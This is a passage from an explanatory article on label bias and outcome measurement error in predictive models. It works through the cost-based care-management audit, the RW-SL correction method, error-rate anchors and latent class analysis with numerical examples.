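*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) raises the problem for stroke prediction. A stroke appears in hospital records only if the patient seeks care and a physician orders the right tests and interprets them correctly. The label "stroke" therefore partly records who goes to hospital and who gets tested there.

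Suppose 1,000 people see a physician regularly and another 1,000 rarely do, and 20 people in each group have a stroke. If 18 of the strokes in the first group are diagnosed but only 12 in the second, a model trained on these diagnoses will estimate the risk of stroke at 1.8% for the first group and 1.2% for the second, so regular check-ups will appear to be associated with a 50% higher risk. A hospital that relied on these estimates would direct its attention towards the people who already receive the most care.

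The inputs have the same weakness. High blood pressure helps to predict a stroke, but records show it only for people who have had their blood pressure measured. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that because health data mismeasure both the inputs and the outcomes, algorithms can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. Later records can correct a few of these errors, but only for people who went to hospital. Patients whom an emergency department sends home with an undetected stroke often return to hospital soon afterwards, and researchers can use the second visit to identify the missed diagnosis.

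Patients who reach a hospital may not get the right test either. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) find that physicians test for heart attack both too much and too little, and confirm this using differences in testing between shifts. Financial incentives can't easily explain errors in both directions. The researchers offer suggestive evidence that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain. If so, heart attacks without chest pain are more likely to go untested, and a developer who treats "no diagnosis" as "no heart attack" will train a model to miss the same patients.

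### Audits and rules since 2019

Obermeyer and his co-authors hoped other manufacturers would follow the example of the one they worked with. Research on labels has continued, but it offers little evidence that health systems have stopped using cost to measure need. Most of the recent work is about how to find bad labels.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) repeats the comparison of labels on the care-management data and looks for errors within smaller groups, such as patients with high blood pressure. It compares two regression models with the same inputs, one trained to predict cost and the other the number of conditions. The cost model underestimated Black patients' illness relative to white patients' by 0.47 more conditions per patient than the condition model did. This supports the original finding, but the result comes from the same data rather than from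 another health system.

The new audit also found that the cost model overestimated women's number of conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on conditions showed no such gap. Women may have medical costs, such as those from pregnancy, that have little to do with chronic illness. A check for racial bias alone would have missed this gap. An overall check can miss errors as well. When the researchers converted the commercial score into a prediction of illness, the prediction was too high for healthy patients and too low for sick ones, and the two errors cancelled out in the average.

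The law did not require anyone to look for such problems when the original audit appeared. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the algorithm complied with privacy law, used no racial attribute and broke no regulator's rule. A ban on using race as an input would not have affected it. A rule to catch this kind of bias would have to make developers state what the label is and show how it relates to the programme's purpose. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* takes a step towards this by proposing "data bias profiles" with the European Union's AI Act in mind, and it distinguishes label bias from the underrepresentation of some groups in the data. However, it is a research proposal and places no obligation on hospitals.

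*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before a hospital uses it, comes closer to a working test. It checks whether a model's scores and patients' clinical need have a rank correlation of at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. The measure of need must come from outside the data that feed the model, and it must not be derived from the model's label or the data used to construct it. A clinician must also be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use.

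Total cost clearly fails as a measure of need under these conditions. A count of diagnoses is doubtful, since the same diagnoses often serve as inputs. Blood pressure and laboratory results look better for a model built on insurance claims. If a hospital has no measure that meets all the conditions, *RISED* classes the result as "diagnostic" rather than as a failure, and recommends obtaining a better measure. This label accurately reflects the limits of the hospital's data, but it lets a hospital with poor data go ahead without ever passing the test.

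The method that exposed the cost label also doesn't transfer to every new system. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of how language models simulate mental health patients, points out that Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by asking what the algorithm predicted. Nobody can usefully ask this of a language model, because its developers trained it largely to predict the next piece of text, which gives an auditor nothing like a column of medical costs to compare with illness.

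## Correcting a model when the decision changes the outcome and its record

The care programme in the health audit could change both patients' health and how closely their bills reflected it. Guerdan and colleagues designed the method in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* for decisions that can have both effects.

Researchers could already correct for each half of the problem separately. Methods for handling *label noise*, meaning errors in training labels, assumed that the decision had no effect on the outcome. Methods for predicting the outcome under a given decision assumed that the outcome was recorded correctly. Medical statisticians had come closer by adjusting a treatment's estimated effect for a mismeasured outcome. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) describes one such correction, by Shu and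 Yi, which assumes the same error rates for treated and untreated people. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) lets the rates differ between the arms of a trial. Both methods estimate an average effect, but a clinic choosing patients needs to estimate each patient's risk.

Ignoring the difference in error rates can badly distort the estimated effect of a decision. Suppose the clinic's programme has no effect on patients' health, so 20% need extra care whether or not they enrol. Among patients left out, α is 10% and β is 30%. Closer supervision changes these to 30% and 10% among enrolled patients. The error equation then gives high bills for 22% of the patients left out and 42% of those enrolled, so the programme appears to almost double the need for extra care.

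Anyone who knows the error rates can run the equation backwards:

chance of need = (chance of high bills − α) ÷ (1 − α − β)

Correcting with the error rates for patients who were not enrolled changes their figure from 22% to the correct 20%. Applying those rates to the enrolled patients changes 42% to 53%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Using the enrolled patients' own error rates gives 20%. The idea of using separate rates for each decision comes from an earlier workshop paper, *Counterfactual Decision Support Under Treatment-Conditional Outcome Measurement Error*.

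### The audit data, split by enrolment

To see whether error rates differ in practice, Guerdan and colleagues used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues published with their audit. To protect privacy, the public version contains artificial records generated to match the statistical patterns in the real ones. Guerdan and colleagues treated the number of active chronic conditions as the target outcome and cost as the proxy, and turned each into a yes-or-no value at the 55th percentile, the health system's threshold for referring patients to their physicians.

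| Records | Number | False positive rate (α) | False negative rate (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Among enrolled patients with few chronic conditions, 64% had high costs, compared with 37% overall. Enrolled patients with many conditions were much less likely to have low costs. When the researchers used the software to generate a second set of artificial records, these rates for enrolled patients were 65% and 14%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in one dataset.

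The pattern fits the idea that closer supervision generates costs but doesn't prove it, because the health system used a score that predicted cost to help choose patients. In the original audit, enrolled patients made up 1.3% of observations but 2.9% of costs, so they cost more than twice the average. The programme may have caused some of the difference, but the score was built to find expensive patients.

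Selection alone could produce the whole gap. A clinic might have 1,000 patients with few conditions, of whom 370 have high bills. If it enrols 64 of those 370 and 36 of the other 630, the false positive rate among enrolled patients is 64%, even though the programme hasn't changed any bills. The clinic could likewise enrol 87 ill patients with high bills and 13 with low ones, for a false negative rate of 13%.

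The yes-or-no cut-off adds to the difficulty because "many conditions" covers everyone above it, from the moderately ill to the gravely ill. Enrolled patients in the original audit had about two and a half times the average number of conditions, and a patient with six conditions is less likely to have low bills than a patient with two. The count of conditions may also depend on enrolment, because a patient who sees clinicians more often has more chances to be diagnosed.

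Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients could explain the gap. They could not take the analysis further because the public data lack the covariates a developer would need to retrain the algorithm. They also don't think the gap undermines the audit's main finding about race, since Obermeyer and colleagues had found no sign that the programme affected Black and white patients differently.

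The gap matters less in this health system if the aim is to predict how patients would fare without the programme. About 99% of the records belong to patients who were not enrolled, so the overall error rates are nearly the same as the rates for those patients. A system that enrolled half its patients could not assume that the two were close.

### What the method assumes

Guerdan and colleagues write T for the decision, with 0 for leaving a patient out and 1 for enrolling them. Their method depends on four assumptions.

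| Assumption | What it requires at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Fixed error rates | Among patients with the same need and the same decision, nothing else in the file affects whether the bills are wrong |
| Consistency | The need and bills of a patient who was left out are the ones that leaving them out would produce, and likewise for enrolment |
| Ignorability | Among patients with identical files, the clinic's choice of whom to enrol had nothing to do with how they would fare or what they would cost |
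| Positivity | Every kind of patient had some chance of being enrolled and some chance of being left out |

They also need α and β to add up to less than 1 for each decision.

Consistency requires "enrolled" to mean the same thing for every patient. If some enrolled patients get weekly visits and others a single phone call, a yes-or-no value for enrolment does not record a difference that affects both their health and their bills. Consistency also fails if one patient's enrolment affects other patients, for instance by leaving nurses less time for them.

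A clinic can partly check positivity by looking for kinds of patients who always received the same decision. Guerdan and colleagues think the assumption is often reasonable, because organisations usually handle clear-cut cases another way and use a model only for uncertain ones. But patients in the audit who scored below the 55th percentile may have had almost no chance of enrolling. If so, the records would contain very little evidence about how these patients would fare in the programme.

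A clinic cannot check ignorability from its own records. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) describe a trade-off between ignorability and positivity in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*. Recording more facts about each patient makes it more plausible that the file includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. But it also means fewer patients are alike, which makes positivity harder to satisfy and to check.

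### Charging the model for a label that may be wrong

The correction for faulty labels comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013). It changes the *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. Training searches for the model with the lowest average loss. L1 is the loss if the patient needs care, and L0 is the loss if not. With squared loss, for example, a predicted 60% chance of needing care gives L1 = 0.4² = 0.16 and L0 = 0.6² = 0.36.

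The clinic can't calculate this loss, because it doesn't know who needed care. It knows only who had high bills. Natarajan and colleagues therefore look for two substitute charges, C1 for a patient with high bills and C0 for a patient with low bills, that equal the true loss on average. A patient who needs care has high bills with probability 1 − β and low bills with probability β. A patient who doesn't need care has high bills with probability α. The charges must therefore satisfy two equations:

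(1 − β) × C1 + β × C0 = L1

α × C1 + (1 − α) × C0 = L0

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − α and the second by β, then subtracting, removes C0 and leaves C1. Similar steps give C0:

C1 = [(1 − α) × L1 − β × L0] ÷ (1 − α − β)

C0 = [(1 − β) × L0 − α × L1] ÷ (1 − α − β)

Guerdan and colleagues call this pair of charges the *surrogate loss*. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the divisor is 0.6, and the charges are:

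high bills: 1.5 × L1 − 0.5 × L0

low bills: 1.167 × L0 − 0.167 × L1

For a patient who needs care, the average charge is 0.7 of the first plus 0.3 of the second, or 1.05 L1 − 0.35 L0 + 0.35 L0 − 0.05 L1, which equals L1. For a patient who doesn't need care, it is 0.1 of the first plus 0.9 of the second, or 0.15 L1 − 0.05 L0 + 1.05 L0 − 0.15 L1, which equals L0. The average is right in both cases, even though the clinic never learns whether the patient needs care.

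For example, if 60 of 100 similar patients need care, on average 46 of the 100 will have high bills. A model trained in the ordinary way gives these patients a score of 46%. With the corrected losses, the total loss for 46 patients with high bills and 54 with low bills is 60 × L1 + 40 × L0, the same as if the clinic had the true outcomes, so the model predicts 60%.

The corrected loss for an individual patient can be negative or larger than either possible true loss. If the model predicts 90%, the true squared loss is 0.01 or 0.81, but the corrected loss is −0.39 for a patient with high bills and 0.94 for one with low bills. The gap between the two corrected losses is always the gap between the true losses divided by 1 − α − β, which makes it two-thirds wider here. Each patient's label therefore has more influence on the model, and the result depends more on which patients happen to be in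 the data.

Natarajan and colleagues also show that common losses such as squared and logistic loss stay convex after the change. With a convex loss, at least for simple models, a search for the minimum can't get stuck at a point that is lower than those around it but not the lowest overall. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not generally stay convex.

A clinic that only needs a yes or no can train on bills as usual and lower its cut-off from 50% to 40%. Here, 40% is the chance of high bills for a patient whose true risk is 50%. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a closely related approach, which penalizes errors on one label more than errors on the other, also works. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), a longer version of their work, extends both approaches to cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other, such as overlooking an ill patient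 rather than enrolling a healthy one.

### Making the patients left out resemble everyone

The surrogate loss requires the right error rates for each decision, so a developer who wants to predict need without the programme has to train only on patients the clinic left out of it. These patients may differ from those the clinic will use the model on.

Suppose 400 of the clinic's 1,000 patients had a hospital stay last year. The clinic enrolled 300 of them and 100 of the other 600.

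| | All patients | Left out | Chance of being left out | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay last year | 400 | 100 | 25% | 2.4 |
| No hospital stay | 600 | 500 | 83% | 0.72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | |

Patients with a hospital stay make up 40% of all patients but only a sixth of those left out. To restore the balance, the developer multiplies each patient's loss by a weight:

weight = p(T = t) ÷ p(T = t given x)

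The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who received decision t, and the bottom is the share among patients with the same covariates, x. For a patient with a hospital stay, the weight is 0.60 ÷ 0.25, or 2.4. The 100 such patients then count as 240, and the 500 others count as 360, which restores the 40% to 60% split between patients with and without a hospital stay.

The weight has to be the share of patients of type x among everyone, divided by their share among those who received decision t. Bayes' rule turns that ratio into the fraction above, which is easier to estimate because a developer can train a model to predict the decision from the file. The predicted chance of enrolment is called the *propensity score*. Guerdan and colleagues take this step from Johansson and colleagues, who prove that the weighted loss equals the loss over the whole population.

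A deliberately crude model that gives every patient the same score shows how the two corrections combine. Suppose that without the programme, 80% of patients with a hospital stay and 20% of the others would need care, or 44% of all patients. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, then among the patients left out of the programme, 58 of the 100 with a hospital stay and 110 of the 500 without one have high bills.

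| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Error rates only | 30% |
| Weights only | 36.4% |
| Both | 44% |

A model that scored the two groups separately would not need the weights in this example. It would be trained on recorded rates of 58% and 22%, which the surrogate loss would correct to 80% and 20%. Weights are useful when a model is too simple to fit every group well, because they prioritise its fit to the patients it will actually score.

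They also make the results less stable. If a kind of patient had only a 1% chance of being left out, the weight would be 60, and one patient's bills could noticeably shift the model. A small mistake in the propensity score can also change the weight a lot. If the developer estimated that 1% chance as 2%, the weight would fall to 30.

### The algorithm step by step

Guerdan and colleagues call the combined procedure *re-weighted risk minimization with a surrogate loss*, or RW-SL. For the clinic, it works like this:

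1. The developer decides which question the model should answer. To find patients who would do badly without the programme, t is 0.
2. The developer divides the past records at random into three parts.
3. The first part provides estimates of α and β for patients who received decision t. The records alone can't supply these, so the developer also needs outside knowledge about the true outcome.
4. On the second part, which includes enrolled patients as well as those left out, the developer trains a model to predict the decision from the covariates. This gives the propensity scores.
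5. On the third part, the developer keeps only the patients who received decision t. Each patient gets a weight from step 4 and a charge that depends on their bills and the error rates from step 3.
6. The developer trains the final model to make the average of weight times charge as small as possible.

Using separate parts of the data keeps quirks of the same few patients from influencing both the corrections and the final model, but it leaves less data for each step. Guerdan and colleagues therefore offer a version that rotates the parts, so that every record is used in each step, and combines the results. To predict outcomes under both decisions, the developer runs the procedure twice, with a different pair of error rates each time.

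With the correct error rates and weights, the quantity in step 6 is guaranteed to equal, on average, the loss that the developer would calculate if everyone's true outcome under decision t were known. In the proof, consistency and ignorability allow the bills of patients who received decision t to stand in for what other patients with the same files would have cost, positivity keeps the weights finite, and fixed error rates make the surrogate loss correct. The average is over many possible datasets, and Guerdan and colleagues don't prove how close the model will be with a given number of patients.

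### When some patients' labels are worse than others'

The assumption of fixed error rates is the easiest to doubt. In the earlier example of a village and a town, where ill villagers were more likely to have low bills, a villager with a 60% chance of needing care scored 31.5% and a townsperson with a 45% chance scored 33.6%. If the clinic corrects both scores with the town's error rates, the townsperson's rises to the correct 45%, but the villager's rises only to 42%. The villager still scores lower, and the gap grows from about 2 points to 3 because the correction widens every difference between scores, including those caused by measurement error.

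Guerdan and colleagues accept that fixed rates can be unreasonable, and name the health audit as one such case. They kept the assumption to focus on the effects of decisions, and suggest combining their method with *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, which builds a surrogate loss from separate error rates for each group. That paper also corrects any fairness constraint in the same way. In one of its examples, two groups are identical, but the second group's negative labels are wrong 70% of the time. A model required to find the same share of recorded positives in both groups finds only half of the true positives in the first group, even though that group's labels are perfect and the model could otherwise have predicted its outcomes without error.

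Combining the methods requires more knowledge than most organisations have. Even with only two groups and two possible decisions, a developer needs eight error rates. The public audit data contain only 452 enrolled patients. If about a fifth of them are Black, as in the original audit, a developer would have fewer than 100 records of enrolled Black patients to learn from.

### What the physicians knew

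Guerdan and colleagues consider ignorability the most demanding of their causal assumptions. In the hospital-stay example, 320 of the 400 patients with a stay would need care without the programme. Suppose the physicians could see frailty that the file didn't show, and 260 of the 300 patients they enrolled were among those 320. Only 60 of the 100 patients they left out would then need care. RW-SL would correct these 100 patients' bills accurately but estimate a risk of 60%, when the risk for everyone with such a file is 80%. The weight of 2.4 would give this misleading group more influence.

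Different weights could fix this in theory, but Johansson and colleagues point out that the weights would have to depend on the outcome as well as the file, and nobody can work them out from the recorded data. A developer can instead calculate the worst case over a range of plausible weights.

Other researchers replace ignorability with a different assumption. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (2023) considers decisions such as whether to remove a child from home, where information about some confounders is missing under one of the decisions, and relies partly on differences between decision-makers. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) assumes that the records contain a faulty measurement of the hidden confounder, such as a rough frailty score, whose error may depend on the patient's true frailty but not on the treatment or anything else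 in the file. This method addresses measurement error in a cause of the decision rather than in the outcome, as RW-SL does, though a clinic's records could easily contain both.

### Labels with almost no information

As α + β approaches 1, the divisor in the surrogate loss approaches zero. At exactly 1, people who need care are no more likely to have high bills than people who don't, so bills contain no information about need for a correction to recover. Above 1, people with high bills would be less likely to need care than people without them.

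The correction becomes unreliable well before that point. In Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, the error due to limited data grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − α − β). In the re-analysis of the audit data, α and β add up to 0.75 overall and 0.77 among enrolled patients, so the correction would multiply any chance error in the rate of high bills by about four. With 452 patients, an error of 2 percentage points is ordinary, and the correction would turn it into nearly 9. These figures depend on the cutoff between high and low, but the method would need a lot of data in the case that motivates it.

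### When the proxy measures something else

The formulas work for any pair of yes-or-no outcomes, so applying them won't reveal whether a developer has chosen the wrong pair. Guerdan and colleagues give an example from child welfare, where a model may predict a long-term outcome while social workers are weighing immediate threats to a child's safety. An agency could count how often the two disagree and use the resulting rates as α and β. But these error rates would vary from case to case, because whether a child in immediate danger enters foster care the next year depends on the child's age, the relatives who could help and the agency's own actions.

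The agency would also have to define danger before it could count anything. If social workers disagree about the definition, each one produces different error rates and a different "corrected" model. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that developers consult experts and decision-makers about whether a proxy is valid before deciding whether to correct it. This is hard even in medicine. Their own re-analysis uses a count of diagnoses to stand in for the true outcome, and they describe that count as imperfect.

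## Estimating error rates when the true outcome is never recorded

RW-SL needs values for α and β to correct errors. A clinic whose files never record need can't get these values by counting mistakes, so it has to use outside knowledge. Guerdan and colleagues show that two facts about the true risk are enough to estimate them for each decision, provided the facts are right.

### Two points on a line

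The error equation describes a straight line on a graph with the chance of need on the horizontal axis and the chance of high bills on the vertical axis. The line starts at α, for a patient with no chance of needing care, and ends at 1 − β, for a patient who is certain to need it. Two points determine a straight line, so a developer who knows the true risk and the proxy risk at two different points on the line can calculate α and β.

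A model trained on bills estimates the proxy risk, so estimating the true risk requires other information. An *anchor assumption* is the assumption that the true risk is known at some point on the line.

| Anchor | What the developer assumes | What follows | When it might be reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min | Somebody has no chance of the target outcome | The lowest proxy risk equals α | A very accurate test has ruled out the disease in some patients |
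| Max | Somebody is certain to have the target outcome | The highest proxy risk equals 1 − β | Biopsies have confirmed the disease in some patients |
| Base rate | The average true risk has a known value | The average proxy risk is the height of the line at that value | Researchers have estimated how many heart attacks go undiagnosed |

To use the min anchor, the developer doesn't need to know which patient has no true risk. Proxy risk rises with true risk as long as α and β add up to less than 1, so the patient with the lowest true risk also has the lowest proxy risk.

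Any two of the three anchors are enough to estimate α and β. A developer who already knows α or β from another study can use it in place of one anchor, unless the remaining anchor gives the same end of the line. A known α and a min anchor both give the left-hand end, and a known β and a max anchor both give the right-hand end.

Each anchor has to hold under the decision whose outcome the model predicts. If the clinic wants to predict need without the programme, it has to know what share of its patients would need care if it enrolled nobody. A survey that includes patients already in the programme measures a slightly different share.

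### When nobody is certain to need care

Suppose the clinic's model of bills, for patients left out of the programme, gives a lowest risk of 10% and an average of 28%. A health survey suggests that 30% of these patients need care. If some patients have no chance of needing care, α is 0.10. The base rate then gives β:

0.28 = (1 − β) × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70

This makes 1 − β equal to 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70, so β is 0.30.

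Without the survey, the developer might assume that at least one patient is certain to need care. If the sickest patient actually has an 85% chance, the highest proxy risk is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 61%. Using the max anchor, the developer would take 61% as the proxy risk of a patient certain to need care and estimate β as 0.39. The corrected scores would then be too high. The patient with an 85% chance would get a score of 100%, and one with a 50% chance would get 59%. The patients would still be ranked correctly, but a clinic with a 50% cut-off would enrol everyone whose true risk is above 42.5%.

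A developer would need all three anchors to notice that something was wrong, because the only sign is that the stretched scores average 35% while the survey found 30%. Even then, the mismatch wouldn't show which assumption to drop.

The estimate of β is also sensitive to the base rate. A survey figure of 25% would have given a β of 0.18, and 35% would have given 0.39. But the base-rate method at least relies on an average over many patients. The min and max anchors depend on the model's most extreme predictions, so a single overconfident prediction can change the correction for every patient.

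### A test with artificial people

Guerdan and colleagues first tested RW-SL on artificial data, where they could see every potential outcome. Each of 60,000 simulated people had one covariate, linked by a wavy curve to their true risk under each decision. Their chance of treatment ranged from 15% to 85%. The labels of treated people were always right, while those of untreated people were wrong at rates that added up to 0.4. The min and max anchor assumptions held by design.

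The models had to predict the outcome without treatment. The table gives their average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | α = 0, β = 0.4 | α = 0.1, β = 0.3 | α = 0.2, β = 0.2 | α = 0.3, β = 0.1 | α = 0.4, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true outcomes without treatment | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| RW-SL, known error rates | 73.7% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| RW-SL, estimated error rates | 69.1% | 66.0% | 66.6% | 68.4% | 64.6% |
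| Ignores label error | 51.4% | 68.2% | 75.1% | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| Ignores the decision, has correct labels | 61.6% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| Ignores both | 54.2% | 53.0% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 46.8% |

With known error rates, RW-SL came within 5 points of the model trained on the true outcomes. It lost another 5 to 10 points when the rates had to be estimated, even though both anchor assumptions held exactly. Guerdan and colleagues attribute this loss to errors in the estimated rates and weights.

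When the error was symmetric, the model with no correction for label error did best, beating even RW-SL with known error rates. Accuracy here depends only on which side of 50% a score falls, and symmetric error doesn't move any score across that line. The uncorrected model also avoids the instability that the surrogate loss and weights add. But it fails when all the error is in one direction. With α at 0.4 and β at 0, anyone whose true risk is above 17% gets a score above 50%.

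RW-SL with estimated rates clearly outperformed this simpler model only in the two most lopsided cases. It performed about the same when α was 0.3 and worse in the other two. That is little benefit for a developer who has to estimate the rates and needs only a yes or no at a 50% threshold. The case for correction is stronger if the clinic uses the probabilities themselves, because symmetric error still pulls them towards 50%.

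Re-weighting added 5 to 7 points when the developer knew the error rates, but made no consistent difference when the developer had to estimate them. Even with correct labels, a model that didn't account for the decision learned a blend of the two risk curves, and its accuracy levelled off well before 60,000 samples.

### Oregon's insurance lottery and a job-training trial

In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Guerdan and colleagues used data on 12,994 people from the resulting study, the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, to predict who would be diagnosed with a chronic condition within a year. Only about 30% of the people selected in the lottery enrolled, so the "treatment" was the opportunity to enrol. (The paper calls the programme Medicare, which is the programme for older people.)

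Their other dataset, JOBS, came from a trial of a retraining programme for people on low incomes, and the outcome was unemployment. It had 297 people who received the retraining and 425 who did not. To imitate the selection bias in ordinary records, the researchers added 2,490 people from the general population, who were better off and better educated, to the training data but not the test data. In Oregon they imitated it by removing lottery winners above the poverty line.

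In both datasets, the researchers treated the recorded outcome as the truth and introduced errors by flipping some of the untreated group's labels at rates they chose. Because nobody can observe a real person under both decisions, they compared the models on the average effect of treatment. In Oregon, winning the lottery raised diagnoses by 1.5 percentage points, and in the other dataset, retraining lowered unemployment by 7.7 points.

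With known error rates, RW-SL estimated these effects about as well as a model trained on the unflipped labels. With estimated rates, it did well using the min anchor and the base rate together, but badly using any pair that included the max anchor. In the Oregon data, the highest estimated risk was about 85% for people who lost the lottery and 81% for those who won, so nobody was certain to be diagnosed. The max anchor failed in the JOBS data too.

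The researchers found this out by training a model on the true labels, which a clinic would not have. They also knew the exact base rate because they had those labels. The good result with the base rate therefore shows that the method works when given the correct rate, which a clinic would still have to find itself.

Re-weighting did not help in either dataset. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their neural networks were flexible enough to fit each kind of person without it, much as a model that scores patients with and without a hospital stay separately does not need weights.

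These tests are easier than real life in one respect, because flipping labels at a fixed rate guarantees that error rates don't vary between people. The average effect is also a lenient measure. In Oregon, models that ignored the lottery altogether scored well on it because they predicted an effect near zero and the real effect was tiny.

### Checking a sample of cases

If physicians can assess need at all, the clinic could ask them to assess a random sample of its patients and compare the results with the bills. The clinic can then count the errors in this *validation sample* instead of relying on an assumption about them. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe a family of methods that combine such a sample with easily obtained labels for everybody. Suppose 17% of all patients have high bills. Among 200 patients assessed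 at random, 35 have high bills and 41 need care, a difference of 3 percentage points. Adding that difference to 17% gives an estimate of 20% for the whole clinic. The estimate is right on average, whatever errors the bills contain, because the clinic chose at random whom to assess.

Estimating β this way takes a large sample, because only the patients who need care contribute to it. Out of 100 patients chosen at random, about 20 would need care, and an estimate of 30% for β would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 1,000 patients, the margin would shrink to about 6 points. The clinic would have to do this separately for enrolled patients and for those left out.

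The sample also has to resemble the patients the clinic will use the model on. According to *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking proxy outcomes, standard corrections can leave the bias in place or amplify it if nobody first checks that the sample is representative. If physicians assess only the patients who come to appointments, they will miss the people whose bills are most misleading. Some target outcomes cannot be checked, such as whether a jailed defendant would have missed court.

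### Several faulty records

A clinic with no reliable assessment of need may still be able to estimate error rates from several unreliable ones. Suppose it has two records of need, the bills and a nurse's notes, and neither ever flags a patient who is well. Each flags 140 patients, and 98 patients appear in both. The bills therefore flag 98 of the 140 ill patients in the notes, or 70%. If the bills flag 70% of all ill patients, there must be 140 ÷ 0.70, or 200, of them, which gives the clinic both β and the base rate.

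The calculation works only if a patient missed by one record is no more likely than other ill patients to be missed by the other. Suppose 40 of the 200 never come to the clinic, so they have neither bills nor notes, and each record catches 140 of the remaining 160. About 122 patients then appear in both. The same arithmetic gives a detection rate of 87.5%, and so a β of 12.5%, when the true β is 30%. It also puts the number of ill patients at 160, which leaves out the 40 with the worst access.

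The general version of this reasoning is *latent class analysis*. It treats the true outcome as a hidden category and estimates the base rate and error rates that best explain how often each combination of labels occurs. Its central assumption is *conditional independence*, meaning that among people with the same true outcome, an error in one label does not make errors in the others more or less likely. Comparing the number of independent frequencies in the records with the number of unknown rates gives a rough indication of whether the data can determine those rates.

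| Yes-or-no labels | Independent frequencies | Unknown rates |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 5 |
| Three | 7 | 7 |
| Four | 15 | 9 |
| Two, in two populations | 6 | 6 |

With three labels, the unknowns are the base rate and an α and β for each label. Swapping "ill" and "well" gives a second solution that fits the data just as closely, so the developer must also assume that at least one label is right more often than chance.

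The last row of the table is the Hui-Walter method, introduced in 1980. Medical researchers use it to assess diagnostic tests when they have no perfect test for comparison. The method applies two tests to two populations. The tests must err independently and have the same error rates in both populations, and the disease must be more common in one population than in the other. If it were equally common in both, the second population would add no new information. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) adapts the method to predictive models.

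*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on two public datasets. On breast cancer data, the intervals for the error rates contained the correct values, but the true share of cancers lay outside its interval in both populations. In the census data, the populations were men and women, and the outcome was an income above $50,000. The interval for men contained their true rate, but the interval for women missed theirs by 0.007.

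The method is badly suited to the question behind the health audit. A developer who used Black and white patients as the two populations would have to assume that costs are an equally inaccurate measure of illness in both groups, and the audit disproved that assumption.

### Letting the errors vary

Recent work relaxes the conditional independence assumption by using information about each case. Egami and Shin wanted to use language models to label texts for social science, but some texts are hard for every model. So they assume only that the labels are independent among texts with the same true category and the same recorded features, such as length or writing style. Error rates can then differ from text to text.

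Their method begins by running the error equation backwards, as in the correction of the clinic's bills, but for each label separately. With the correct rates, the resulting quantity averages 1 when the true category is 1 and 0 when it is 0. The rates are themselves estimates, however, so Egami and Shin combine three of these quantities, M₁, M₂ and M₃:

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

If the true category is 1 and mistakes in α and β make each M average 1.05, the combination averages 3 × 1.05² − 2 × 1.05³, or about 0.992, which reduces the error from 5% to less than 1%. The combination protects against small mistakes in α and β, but not against labels that share errors.

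In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, Egami and Shin generated three labels that met the independence assumption. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of runs. When they instead treated the majority vote of the three labels as the truth, the intervals contained it in 1.8% of runs.

Egami and Shin then used 1,412 real online complaints from China, which experts had coded for accusations of official wrongdoing. With labels from three language models, the intervals contained the benchmark in 86.2% of resamples. The figure was 98.1% for a method that used 500 of the experts' labels, and between 15% and 57% when only one model was used. Two of the three models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, came from the same family, although Egami and Shin advise mixing families because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

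A fourth label lets researchers check for shared errors, because the records then contain six more frequencies than there are unknown rates. If no set of rates fits all the frequencies, the labels probably share errors. But a good fit doesn't prove that the errors are independent, and Egami and Shin recommend collecting some trustworthy labels when independence is in serious doubt.

Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes*, apply the same idea to the problem that RW-SL addresses, where a decision affects an outcome nobody records. Their method requires three proxies that are independent among people with the same outcome, decision and covariates. The proxies can all be biased, and their error rates may differ between decisions. Consistency, ignorability and positivity must still hold. The method estimates the average effect of a decision, so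 a clinic could use it to judge whether a programme works but would need more than that average to choose patients.

### Health as a hidden quantity

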